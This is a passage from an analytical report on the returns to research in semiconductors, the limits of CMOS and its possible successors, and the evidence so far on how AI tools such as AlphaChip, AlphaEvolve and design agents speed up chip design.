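### Parallel work and duplication

Twice as many researchers may not produce twice as many results, because some of them will do the same work. Economists allow for this by raising research effort to a power λ:

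growth rate of A = θ × S<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

If λ is 1, there is no duplication. In steady growth, β × g<sub>A</sub> equals λ × g<sub>S</sub>, so r is λ/β, which is still the growth of quality divided by the growth of effort. When Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculation with λ at 3/4, research productivity fell by 5.1 per cent a year instead of 6.8. This lowers β from about 0.2 to 0.15, but r stays at 5.

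Historical data can therefore give a reasonable estimate of r even if they don't show how much research is duplicated. The amount of duplication determines how well a sudden expansion of research would work. If λ is 1, ten times as many researchers make chips improve ten times as fast at first. If λ is 3/4, chips improve 5.6 times as fast, and if λ is 1/2, they improve 3.2 times as fast.

Bloom and colleagues preferred a λ of 1, partly because they expected less duplication when research grows gradually, as it did in chips. They also thought that measuring research by spending already accounts for less talented recruits, because they earn less. Neither reason would apply well to AI systems that add a huge amount of research within a year or two. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of published estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers at any one time.

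### Does the research explain the progress?

Erdil and colleagues propose testing any measure of research by whether it predicts progress better than a model in which research has no effect. When they applied this test to Bloom and colleagues' data for the whole American economy from 1948 to 2014, the research measure failed. Research and productivity had both risen so smoothly that their correlation was 0.974, and the 66 yearly observations held about as much information as three independent ones. If research had no effect, a fit this good would still occur about 13 per cent of the time.

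This problem is worse for the chip estimate. Bloom and colleagues assumed that transistor counts grew at a constant 35 per cent a year, so their series has no fast or slow years to compare with changes in research. A model in which transistor counts double every two years regardless of spending would fit just as well. Nobody believes that model, but rejecting it requires knowing what chip engineers do, because the statistics can't rule it out.

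Research effort and chip progress may also each affect the other. Companies spend more on a technology when it looks promising, and each new generation of chips brought in money for research on the next. Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this in their data.

One case, the chess program Stockfish, has data detailed enough to check the method of dividing growth rates. Its developers test proposed changes on a shared network of computers, and the number of tests per day, used as the measure of research, grew by 23 per cent a year. The program's efficiency, meaning how little computing it needs to play at a given strength, grew by 55 per cent a year. Dividing the growth in efficiency by the growth in research gives an r of 2.4, whereas a full statistical model fitted to 255 measurements gives 0.8, with a standard error of 0.15.

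A likely reason for the gap is that the project was young. Its total amount of testing grew much faster than its tests per day because there had been little testing before. The simple method suits chips better, since their growth was steady for more than 40 years. If the method were still wrong by the same factor of three, r for chips would be about 1.7.

### The critics' case

The longest critique is *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021). Guzey and colleagues first object to the definition of an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that each one raises quality by a fixed percentage. If each idea instead adds a fixed number of transistors, research productivity rose rather than fell. Chips were gaining transistors about 1.16 million times as fast in 2014 as in 1971, with 18 times as many researchers, so productivity by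 this measure increased by a factor of about 64,000.

Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit. They had already written that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. The objection is a fair criticism of the title and of their public claims about dwindling ideas. It does not affect r, which compares research with transistors and does not depend on how an idea is defined. Transistors are also what a forecast of AI's computing supply needs to account for.

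Guzey and colleagues also argue that the 18-fold rise is not robust, and they show how four adjustments could remove it:

- Counting only semiconductor research cuts the rise to 8-fold, as in Bloom and colleagues' own table.
- If half of today's semiconductor research is about solar cells, sensors and other products, the rise is 4-fold.
- If the best engineers have left for software and the average chip researcher now has a quarter as many ideas, there has been no rise at all.
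- If older, more bureaucratic companies make research twice as hard, ideas have become twice as easy to find.

Only the first adjustment uses data on chip research. The factor of two for other products is an assumption, and the factor of four for talent comes from studies of how often mathematically gifted American children later earned patents and doctorates. Guzey and colleagues present the exercise as hypothetical and consider it extremely unlikely that the research needed for each doubling stayed constant. In a reply printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues ask whether anyone really believes that the same number of equally able researchers worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005.

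The argument about talent deserves more weight than the number attached to it. Bloom and colleagues' adjustment works only if companies pay researchers in proportion to what they discover. Guzey and colleagues give the example of Steve Wozniak, who earned $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only 22 per cent more than the average man with a degree. He said that even in high school he could design computers with half as many chips as commercial ones. If pay varies much less than ability, losing talented people would hardly show up in the spending figures.

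If the critics are right, the returns to research, r, are higher than five. A fourfold rise in effective research would make r about 11, because less research would have produced the same progress. Part of the apparent difficulty would also have come from weaknesses in the people and companies, which AI researchers might not share. The critique therefore gives no reason to expect slower self-improvement. The arguments for a lower r are the missing outside research, the small early stock and the result from chess.

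### Why five cannot hold near a ceiling

The central estimate is that the energy efficiency of CMOS can still improve 207-fold, or by 7.7 doublings. With r at 5, that would take 7.7/5 = 1.54 doublings of cumulative research, so cumulative research would have to reach 2.9 times its current total. If it kept growing at 7 per cent a year, that would take about 15 years without any help from AI. The required total would be 2.1 times the current one with r at 7.3, 7.8 times with r at 2.6, and about 23 times with r at 1.7.

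These figures apply an r estimated from transistor counts and prices to energy efficiency, which may follow a different path. They also assume that r stays constant, which it cannot, because CMOS has a limit and the formula A = constant × R<sup>r</sup> does not. With r at 5, the formula predicts a thousandfold improvement from four times the research and a millionfold improvement from 16 times, which is almost 5,000 times the central estimate of what CMOS allows.

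Past data would give little warning of a fall in returns. As an illustration, if r fell in proportion to the room left for improvement, from 5 when quality was negligible to zero at the ceiling, it would still be 4.98 at 1/207 of the ceiling. That difference would be undetectable, because estimates of r range from 4.6 to 7.3 depending on which firms are counted. r would be 3.75 at a quarter of the ceiling, 2.5 at half and 0.5 at nine tenths, so most of the fall would come in the last two doublings of quality. Returns could also start to fall much earlier, one source of gain at a time, as they already have for density.

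## The history of earlier technologies and the prospect of a new one

When one computing technology reaches its limits, computing as a whole can keep improving if engineers can move to another. They have done so several times, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that they will keep doing so: "each time one paradigm runs out of steam, another picks up the pace". Researchers can check how the earlier changes went using long-run data on the cost and energy use of computing.

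### Kurzweil's five technologies

Kurzweil plotted how much computing speed $1,000 bought, adjusted for inflation, for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. The machines used five technologies: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 American census, relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes), vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and integrated circuits, the only one of the five that Moore's law describes.

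In his account, every technology follows an S-curve, and a new one takes over as the old one levels off, so the combined curve keeps rising. At an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he gave the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers shrank until they could shrink them no further, and then transistors replaced them.

The combined curve also bent upwards. By Kurzweil's reckoning, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He explains this with a model in which V is computing power per dollar, W is the knowledge of how to build computers, and N is the money spent on computing:

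V ∝ W and dW/dt ∝ N × V

If N is constant, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its current level, which is ordinary exponential growth. If N grows exponentially, the growth rate also rises exponentially. The equations contain no limit because Kurzweil assumes that a new technology will be ready whenever an old one nears its limit.

Kurzweil also predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, that three-dimensional circuits would follow as the sixth technology, and that a thousand dollars would buy 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second around 2023. At its 2023 price, an H100 delivered 3.3 × 10<sup>13</sup> 16-bit operations per second per thousand dollars, 600 times less than he forecast. Even the chip's highest figure, 4,000 trillion lower-precision operations per second with half the weights at zero, falls short by a factor of 150 after adjusting for price. At the recent growth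 rate of 49 per cent a year, closing the gap would take 13 to 16 years. Kurzweil was right that shrinking flat circuits would deliver less by now and that manufacturers would start to stack circuits, but the stacked circuits still use the same silicon technology.

### Did the replacements come on time?

The economist William Nordhaus compiled a longer record of costs in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007). It covers 253 devices, beginning with a person adding and multiplying by hand. He measured the cost of a standard set of tasks, including running costs, and changed the tasks from simple addition to modern benchmark programs as machines became more capable. The table gives his estimates of how fast the cost fell, as continuously compounded rates.

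| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve | Main technologies in his data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years | Hand, mechanical, electromechanical, relays |
| 1945–55 | 45% | 1.5 years | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–65 | 43% | 1.6 years | Tubes, then transistors |
| 1965–75 | 36% | 1.9 years | Transistors, first microprocessors |
| 1975–85 | 22% | 3.2 years | Microprocessors |
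| 1985–95 | 74% | 0.9 years | Microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | Microprocessors |

Progress before 1945 was so slow that its estimated rate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Nordhaus instead compared typical machines from successive periods, he found that costs fell by 1 to 5 per cent a year. Kurzweil's three-year doubling would require 23 per cent. The two series don't measure quite the same thing, and Nordhaus warns of large errors in the early data. But his figures show one large acceleration around 1944 rather than a steady rise through several technologies.

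After 1945, changes in the rate of progress did not coincide with changes in technology. If old technologies level off and new ones revive progress, progress should be slowest just before a new technology replaces an old one. But the slowest decade began four years after the first microprocessor, and Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. The rate of progress then more than tripled without any new technology.

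Energy data show a similar pattern. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) divided the computations each machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used. This efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. For vacuum-tube computers it doubled every 1.35 years until 1958, so by this measure tubes had not levelled off when transistors replaced them. Efficiency rose even faster during the switch, then more slowly once designers had settled on separate transistors. During the switch, the best and worst machines on the market differed in efficiency by a factor of about 100.

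The end of Dennard scaling was a better test of Kurzweil's argument, because an important source of gains ran out. Koomey re-examined the data after 2000 in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* and found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years. New figures from the chip company AMD for 2008 to 2016 matched this trend almost exactly. Over sixteen years, that rate gives a 71-fold improvement, compared with about 1,170-fold at the old rate, and no new technology made up the difference.

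The 2011 paper projected that the old rate would continue, although its data already included nine years of slower progress. Koomey (2010) reported that a single exponential explained 98.3 per cent of the variation since 1946. A trend line that covers many orders of magnitude can fit that well even if progress has recently slowed.

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the cost of computation kept falling at its long-run rate until the mid-2010s and fell more slowly after that. Chip makers therefore kept cutting costs for more than a decade after voltage scaling ended, while still using CMOS.

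A wider set of data supports Kurzweil's claim of acceleration. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) analysed six series on storing, sending and processing information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only record-setting devices, tested whether the doubling time was constant, and found that it had shrunk in all six series.

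Three kinds of curve fitted the records about equally well. Kurzweil's double exponential fitted slightly worse than the other two. One of those joins two ordinary exponentials at a break. In the other, the doubling time shrinks steadily until it reaches zero on a particular date, when the formula gives infinite performance. Nagy and colleagues point out that such growth must break down before then. The three curves stay close together over the period with data but diverge widely afterwards, so their fit is little help in forecasting.

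### How much four transitions can prove

Five technologies give only four transitions. If each replacement had an independent probability p of arriving in time, the chance that all four did would be p<sup>4</sup>. With p at only 0.47, this chance is about one in twenty. By the usual statistical standard, the record is therefore compatible with a slightly less than even chance that the next replacement arrives in time.

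The number of transitions also depends on where the historian draws the boundaries. Kurzweil counts five technologies, Nordhaus seven stages including calculation by hand, and Nagy and colleagues four kinds of calculating machine. In Nordhaus's data, relay computers appear only from 1939 to 1944, and vacuum tubes first appear in 1942. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that people can tell any story they like if they choose the segments afterwards.

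Even fewer of these transitions count as changes of paradigm under the criteria that Ho and colleagues use for the present one. Like today's computers, a typical vacuum-tube computer of the 1950s was digital, represented its state electrically, discarded information as it worked and kept memory apart from logic. By those criteria, the moves from tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits were improvements within one broad kind of computing. Only the move from relays to electronics looks like the change engineers would need to make to escape the limits of CMOS.

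The move from relays to vacuum tubes made computers much faster because electrons are much easier to move than the metal parts in relays. ENIAC, the American vacuum-tube computer announced in 1946, was about a thousand times faster than relay machines, according to Koomey and colleagues. No successor to CMOS can gain speed in the same way, because CMOS devices already move only electrons.

Some trends have also ended without a successor, as the rise in clock speed did. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a short 2014 survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that a graph in Kurzweil's 2005 book still showed that trend continuing, because he had relied on a 2002 industry roadmap. He could reply that his law concerns computing per dollar, which kept improving. But anyone who chooses the measure after seeing which trends survived will find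 more continuity than a forecaster could have counted on.

The past suggests looking for a successor that is already working and on sale before it is needed to keep up the rate of improvement. Nordhaus dates the invention of the transistor to 1947 and its introduction into computers to 1953–56, when tube machines were still improving fast.

### The candidates

Two-dimensional materials and carbon nanotubes reduce the leakage that gets worse as a transistor's channel gets shorter. A sheet of molybdenum disulphide is three atoms thick and a nanotube is about a nanometre across, so a gate can control a much shorter channel than in silicon. Manufacturers could also add these materials at temperatures low enough not to damage finished circuits underneath, which would let them stack logic and shorten wires. Neither material would remove the 60-millivolt limit. In the middle case of Ho and colleagues'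 model, wires account for about half the energy used at the CMOS ceiling. Even a transistor that used no energy would therefore only about double the ceiling, unless it also shortened the wires.

Engineers at MIT built a 16-bit processor from more than 14,000 carbon nanotube transistors in 2019, and a group at Fudan University in Shanghai built a 32-bit one from 5,900 molybdenum disulphide transistors in 2025. By comparison, an Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors. Roughly a third of nanotubes grow as metals, which never switch off, so the MIT team had to remove most of these and design circuits that could tolerate the rest. With two-dimensional materials, the main difficulties are growing a defect-free sheet across a whole wafer and attaching metal contacts with low resistance.

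Optical computing aims to reduce the energy used to send data through wires. An electrical signal has to charge the whole length of a wire, whereas light in a waveguide needs little extra energy to travel further. Optical links between chips are already in volume production. Computing with light is harder because light beams pass through one another without interacting, so designers still use electronics for memory and most logic. Optical components are also large, because the infrared light they use has a wavelength of about 440 nanometres inside silicon, nine times the gate spacing of a "3-nanometre" process. The American company Lightmatter reported in 2025 that its optical processor performed 65.5 trillion operations per second at roughly 16-bit precision, using about 80 watts. That is 0.8 trillion operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for an H100.

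Analogue in-memory computing removes the need to fetch weights. Each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. A voltage across the cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and the currents from many cells add up where their wires meet, so one step multiplies and sums a whole column of numbers. In 2023 IBM demonstrated a 64-core chip of this kind that performed up to 9.8 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about what Nvidia's Rubin achieves, although IBM used a much older manufacturing process. But the chip held only about four million weights, and large language models have hundreds of billions. Once thermal noise sets the limit, each extra bit of precision needs about four times as much energy. The conductances also drift, and rewriting them is slow, which makes the approach better suited to running a model than to training one.

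Superconducting logic has wires without resistance and switches that need very little energy, but the usual designs work at about 4 kelvin. Thermodynamics sets a minimum price for that cold. Removing one joule of heat at 4.2 kelvin and releasing it at 300 kelvin takes at least

(300 − 4.2) / 4.2 ≈ 70 joules

and real refrigerators need several times more. The Landauer limit is also 71 times lower at 4.2 kelvin, so the refrigerator's work exactly cancels the advantage. Cooling therefore cannot take irreversible computing past the room-temperature Landauer limit, though it could still bring it much closer than CMOS can get. A team at Yokohama National University built a 4-bit superconducting processor with more than 20,000 junctions around 2020. Junctions are far larger than transistors, and nobody has a superconducting memory dense enough for AI models.

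Reversible logic goes furthest in principle, because the Landauer limit does not apply to it. Forethought suggests that it could conceivably take chips beyond the six orders of magnitude available up to that limit. The circuit has to recover the charge on its wires instead of losing it as heat. If a power supply charges a capacitance C to a voltage V slowly, over a time t, the current is CV/t. In a wire of resistance R, the heat is then

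(CV/t)<sup>2</sup> × R × t = (RC/t) × CV<sup>2</sup>

Taking ten times as long over an operation cuts the energy lost to a tenth. Vaire Computing, a British start-up, has made test chips that recover part of their energy this way. Ho and colleagues point out that designers would have to rework the devices substantially to keep signals in step. Leakage also limits how slowly a circuit can usefully run.

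Slow chips also cost more to buy for the same amount of work. Ten reversible chips, each priced like an H100 and running at a tenth of its speed, would match one H100 and use $300 of electricity over five years instead of $3,000, but they would cost $300,000 instead of $30,000. If both kinds of chip had the same price, the reversible ones would save money overall only if that price were below $300. Reversible computing therefore makes most sense once chips are very cheap or where electricity is extremely scarce. Until chips become that cheap, it would do little for FLOP per dollar.

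None of these candidates is as far along as the transistor was in the mid-1950s. Optical links come closest, but they connect CMOS chips rather than replace them. Engineers are more likely to add optical or in-memory parts to silicon systems first, which would relieve particular bottlenecks but leave the limits on the remaining silicon.

### From the laboratory to the factory

A new technology usually starts worse because the old one has had decades of research. Suppose both follow the formula from the research statistics, in which quality rises as the fifth power of cumulative research, and the new technology is 100 times better for the same amount of research. It would still need 40 per cent of the old technology's total research to match it, since 0.4<sup>5</sup> is about 1/100. If it were 1,000 times better, it would need 25 per cent. The old technology also keeps improving. A new technology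 that can use existing factories and design software needs less research of its own, which favours new channel materials over superconducting or reversible machines.

A new technology often survives this period by serving customers who value something the old one lacks. Early transistors were expensive and unreliable, but hearing aid makers bought them for their small size and low power use. AI companies already spend heavily on specialised chips, so a device that did only matrix multiplication well could find customers long before it could run ordinary software.

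Past delays give a rough idea of the time required.

| Technology | Early demonstration | Volume use | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors in computers | 1947 | around 1960 | 13 years |
| FinFET | 1989 | 2011 | 22 years |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 years |

Extreme-ultraviolet lithography prints finer features with light of a much shorter wavelength. Both it and the FinFET fitted into existing silicon factories, so a device that needed new factories, memory and software could take longer. Researchers made the first nanotube transistors in 1998, and nanotubes have already gone longer without reaching mass production than the FinFET did. If the technologies behind the nanotube processor of 2019 and the molybdenum disulphide processor of 2025 take 13 to 33 years from those dates to reach mass production, they will do so between 2032 and 2058, though neither is certain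 to succeed.

Technical difficulty explains only part of each delay. Adner and Kapoor (2016), in *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, studied ten changes of technology in lithography machines. They argue that the pace depends both on what else has to change before the new technology works and on how far companies can still improve the old one. Extreme-ultraviolet machines needed a powerful light source, new mirrors and new light-sensitive coatings, while chip makers kept extending the older machines by printing each layer in several passes. Replacement is slowest when the new technology depends on other changes and the old one can still improve. Both conditions hold for CMOS, which can still improve perhaps 200-fold. As the remaining room for improvement shrinks, companies will have more reason to develop a replacement quickly.

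AI could shorten the research more than the physical work. Suppose a change of technology takes 20 years, with half spent on theory, simulation and design and half on test wafers, new machines and factories. AI that did the first half a hundred times faster would cut the total to about ten years. Cutting it to about five would also require doing the physical work twice as fast. A wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced factory, so 40 consecutive rounds of trial and error would take about ten years, however quickly researchers analysed the results. Better simulations could reduce the number of rounds, and more factory capacity would allow more experiments in each round.

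Forethought adds that much knowledge in the chip industry passes from master to apprentice, which leaves little text for AI systems to learn from. It expects companies to start with the improvements that have the shortest delays, such as new Nvidia designs that need no changes to a factory, and to look for ways to build factories faster.

Chips could stop improving for a time between CMOS and its successor. If CMOS could improve 240-fold and did so at 40 per cent a year, it would reach its limit after about 16 years, and a successor that took 20 years to develop would arrive four years after that. If AI made progress within CMOS five times faster but only halved the time to a successor, CMOS would reach its limit after about three years and the successor would arrive after ten. Chips would then stop improving for about seven years, even though AI had sped up both technologies.

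## What AI has so far contributed to better chips

AI systems now help with most steps of chip design, but they have improved finished chips only modestly. So far, they have mainly sped up design and reduced engineers' work. Only better finished chips use up the remaining room for improvement, but faster design and saved labour help the industry use it up sooner.

How much AI can help depends partly on how long it takes to test an idea, and that time varies greatly between the stages of chip development.

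| Stage | What AI does in 2026 | Time for a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture (a chip's units and how they work together) | Searches for better rules for single parts, while people set the overall plan | Hours to days in simulation |
| Circuit design and layout | Writes circuit code, shrinks arithmetic units, places blocks | Minutes to hours |
| Verification (checking that the design works) | Writes tests, looks for faults, suggests corrections | Minutes for a small block, days for a whole chip |
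| Process development | Runs and interprets simulations of manufacturing steps | About three months for a wafer to pass through the factory |
| Lithography equipment | Helps to work out the patterns that the machines project | Years for a new machine |
| Materials | Predicts the properties of candidate compounds | Days in simulation, months on a wafer |

Architecture, circuit design and verification are done in software, where a computer can score each attempt. Work on processes, machines and materials has to be tested in physical experiments, which is one reason Forethought expects AI to automate chip research later than software research.

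### Google's chip placement and the dispute over it

A processor contains large blocks called macros, many of them memories, and up to millions of small logic cells. The positions of the macros largely determine how long the wires have to be. Google's researchers trained a program to choose these positions by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the scores it gets. The program divides the chip into a grid and places one macro at a time. A conventional method then places the small cells in clusters, and the program receives a score, for which lower is better:

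cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Each term has no units, and the weights are those used in later independent tests. The program gets its score only after placing the last macro, so it needs many attempts to learn which moves were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) points out this weakness.

Google's first paper on the method, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), reported that it took under six hours to produce layouts at least as good as those of human experts. The strongest alternatives needed experts and took several weeks. *Nature* published a later version in 2021, and Google now calls the method AlphaChip.

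Critics objected that Google had compared its layout method with weak alternatives. In 2022 another group at Google reported better results from simulated annealing, a decades-old method that makes random changes to a layout and keeps every change that improves it. It also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, to avoid getting stuck, but fewer as it goes on. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tested Google's method independently and also found that annealing did well against it.

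Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the independent test by Cheng and colleagues was unfair. They objected that the program had not been allowed to practise on other chips first. On one processor, a version without practice needed 48 hours to approach what a practised version produced in six. They also objected that Cheng's team used a twentieth as many processes to collect experience as Google had, stopped training too early, and tested on 45- and 12-nanometre designs, whereas Google works at 7 nanometres and below. Goldie and colleagues add that Igor Markov, who wrote a critical review of the evidence, did not disclose that he had co-written one of the studies he reviewed or that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software.

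Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip is that the company uses it in its own chips. The TPU v5e went to the factory with 10 AlphaChip layouts, the v5p with 15, and the next generation, Trillium, with 25. In a blind internal comparison in 2020, AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. The programs' licences prevent Google from publishing the details.

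Cheng and colleagues then repeated their tests for the current version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, starting from the pre-trained model that Google released in 2024. They also doubled the suggested training time and added a 7-nanometre academic process. Across three designs in three processes, annealing got a better score than the pre-trained model in six of nine cases and shorter wires in seven. Google's method did better on total timing delay in six of the nine. On the larger designs, human experts beat Google's method in five of six cases. The table gives the results for one large processor in a 45-nanometre process.

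| Method | Score (lower is better) | Wire length | Power | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's method, practised | 0.97 | 33.2 m | 4.57 W | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.88 | 28.9 m | 4.51 W | 896 CPU-hours |
| Commercial program from Cadence | 1.02 | 23.1 m | 4.43 W | 2.6 CPU-hours |
| Human experts | 1.26 | 25.9 m | 4.47 W | none (under 12 hours' work) |

At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues quote, Google's method cost about $2,100 for this one layout and annealing cost $36. The human layout had the worst score of the four but shorter wires than the layouts from Google's method and annealing, so the score was a poor guide to the finished chip for this design.

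The retest addresses most of Google's objections, though it still used half as many processes to collect experience as the *Nature* paper. Because Google has not released all of its data and code, the retest cannot show how well the method works inside Google, where the program can practise on Google's own chips. Google's layouts are clearly good enough for commercial chips, but outsiders have not confirmed that they are better than what a good conventional program would have produced.

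The size of the differences matters more for the ceiling than which method won. The shortest wires in the table are 30 per cent shorter than the longest, but reduce the chip's power by only 3 per cent. For a smaller processor in the 7-nanometre process, Google's method and annealing came within half a per cent of each other. Better placement of macros therefore provides very little of the improvement still possible, and its main benefit is saving weeks of work. A four-week saving would shorten an 18-month project by only about 5 per cent.

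### Searching for better circuits

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better computer code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a person supplies a first version of the program and a test that scores each version. A language model proposes changes, the computer runs and scores the results, and the best correct versions go into the next round. Engineers also describe circuits in code, so the same procedure can work on hardware. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI systems for science, lists hardware circuits, data-centre scheduling and kernels among the things AlphaEvolve has improved. Kernels are the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a chip.

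A better circuit improves the chip itself, whereas a better kernel only gets more out of an existing chip. When the first samples of OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, came back from the factory in May 2026, OpenAI's models tuned a kernel for attention, a central operation in language models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026), the kernel's speed rose from 0.31 to 88.94 per cent of the chip's theoretical limit in about 40 hours. This 287-fold improvement belongs to the software loop, because the chip's limit did not change.

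Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built ArchAgent, a system for designing computer architecture, on AlphaEvolve. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, and when the cache is full, a rule decides what to remove. Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas* reports that ArchAgent took two days to find a rule that made processors 5.3 per cent faster than the best previous rule on a set of Google's workloads. On SPEC06, a benchmark that researchers have studied for many years, it took 18 days to gain 0.9 per cent, about a fiftieth as much per day of search. The two tests differ in other ways, but one would expect this contrast if people had already found most of the gains on the older benchmark.

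OpenAI has published the most detailed figures for AI's effect on a real AI chip. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* gives the improvements over human designs that OpenAI presented at the Hot Chips conference:

- 56 per cent for a circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers;
- 21 per cent for a circuit that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers;
- 10 per cent for a circuit that adds up results in 32 bits;
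- 10 per cent less area for the matrix units, and 8 per cent less for the units that apply one instruction to many numbers.

OpenAI made these measurements itself, and they depend as much on the quality of the human designs as on the quality of the AI. They suggest the models found something new, because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says people had already optimized the components. In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, he describes the results as "massive area reductions". But the gain is smaller for larger units than for single circuits, and it would be smaller still for a whole chip, which also needs memory and long wires.

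Even if a 10 per cent saving applied to the whole chip's energy, it would be small compared with the improvement still possible. On the central estimate, Nvidia's Rubin could improve about 240-fold at 4 bits, which would take 52 successive savings of 10 per cent.

AI may still be able to find larger gains than these. People had fixed the chip's overall plan, and the models searched for better versions of its parts. The biggest past gains in design came from changing the plan, as when tensor cores cut the energy of an operation about eighteenfold. An AI system that did all of Nvidia's research could look for changes of that kind, and results from tuning parts of a fixed plan are weak evidence of how many it would find.

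### Agents that write and check designs

Since 2025, language-model agents have begun to carry out whole sequences of design work. An agent writes code that describes a circuit, runs the engineers' usual software on it, reads the error reports and tries again. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification*, Mohammed (2025) used agents to design and check two simple processors. Each took about a million tokens (pieces of text) of model output. He ran one on an FPGA, a reconfigurable chip. Engineers still had to guide the debugging.

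Later agents work more independently. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), general-purpose coding agents design analog circuits for an old 130-nanometre process. They repeat the loop tens to hundreds of times, and each round takes a few minutes to tens of minutes, so 100 rounds of 20 minutes take about a day and a half. People set the specification and comment at milestones. Verkor, which develops design agents, claims that an agent built an AI accelerator in 80 hours, according to the title of a paper cited in *CHIA* (2026).

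Results from independent tests are less impressive. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (2026) gave 11 leading models 353 tasks in physical design, the stage that turns a circuit description into a layout. The models did much better on tasks that tested concepts than on those that required getting results with the design software. Publicly available models have improved since then, and OpenAI also uses internal models trained for chip design, so the gap may already be smaller.

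The companies that sell design software make much stronger claims. Synopsys says that customers have used DSO.ai, a program that searches for better settings for Synopsys's other tools, on more than 100 commercial designs that they sent to be manufactured. It reports that engineers became more than three times as productive and that chips used up to 25 per cent less power. Empyrean, a Chinese competitor, says its agent cut a layout task from four weeks to one. According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, all such speed figures come from the sellers or their customers, who measure different things against different baselines. The 25 per cent power saving is also the best case, and a chip with poor settings has more to gain than one with good settings.

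Verification suits these agents because the tests are code and established programs can check the answers. Every change an agent proposes still has to pass those checks, which limits the damage from mistakes but also means that a better agent saves little time when the checks are slow. Markov, the critic of Google's method, thinks some of AI's biggest successes are in more modest tasks, such as turning an engineer's written description of a chip's power wiring into a form that design software can use.

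So far, AI has contributed to chip design mostly by saving labour. Borivoje Nikolić, a Berkeley engineer who works on ArchAgent, says the industry is mainly using AI to do existing work more cheaply, while academics are more interested in finding designs that people have missed. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article by an investment research group, puts the labour cost of chip design at more than $80 billion a year, so the potential savings are large. These savings speed up progress only if companies put the freed engineers or money into further research.

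### How much shorter is the design cycle?

The Jalapeño chip is the best evidence that AI has sped up chip design. OpenAI (2026) says it and its partner Broadcom took nine months to go from the initial design to tape-out, when designers send the finished design to the factory. OpenAI believes this is the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind, and says its models sped up "parts of the design and optimization process".

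The time saved on Jalapeño depends on the starting point. Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* counts nine months from the first circuit code, which Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, compares with 18 months to two years under older methods. But Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from hiring the team to tape-out, and Infobae gives just under 20 months from the first architecture to the first chip. If Ho's figure for older methods covers the whole project, Jalapeño was only slightly faster than usual.

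One project also can't show how much of the speed came from AI. The team had no old designs to reuse, which should have slowed it down, but it had experienced engineers, and Broadcom did much of the physical design. No similar team built the same chip without AI for comparison. The team averaged fewer than 100 people, not counting Broadcom's. Richard Ho says that AI made the engineers more productive and did not replace them.

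Shan and colleagues, whom OpenAI invited to test the finished chip, found that on several open models it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. But people designed its architecture, so most of that lead is not evidence of what AI can do. A revised version reportedly delivers up to 25 per cent more performance per watt, which suggests that the quick first design left room for some easy gains.

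The start-up Architect Labs claims a much shorter design cycle. Two people wrote the specification for its Redwood chip, and the company says AI then designed and checked the circuits in under two weeks. But no factory has made Redwood. The design runs on an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip, and its claimed 3.4-fold advantage in performance per watt over a small Nvidia computer is a projection.

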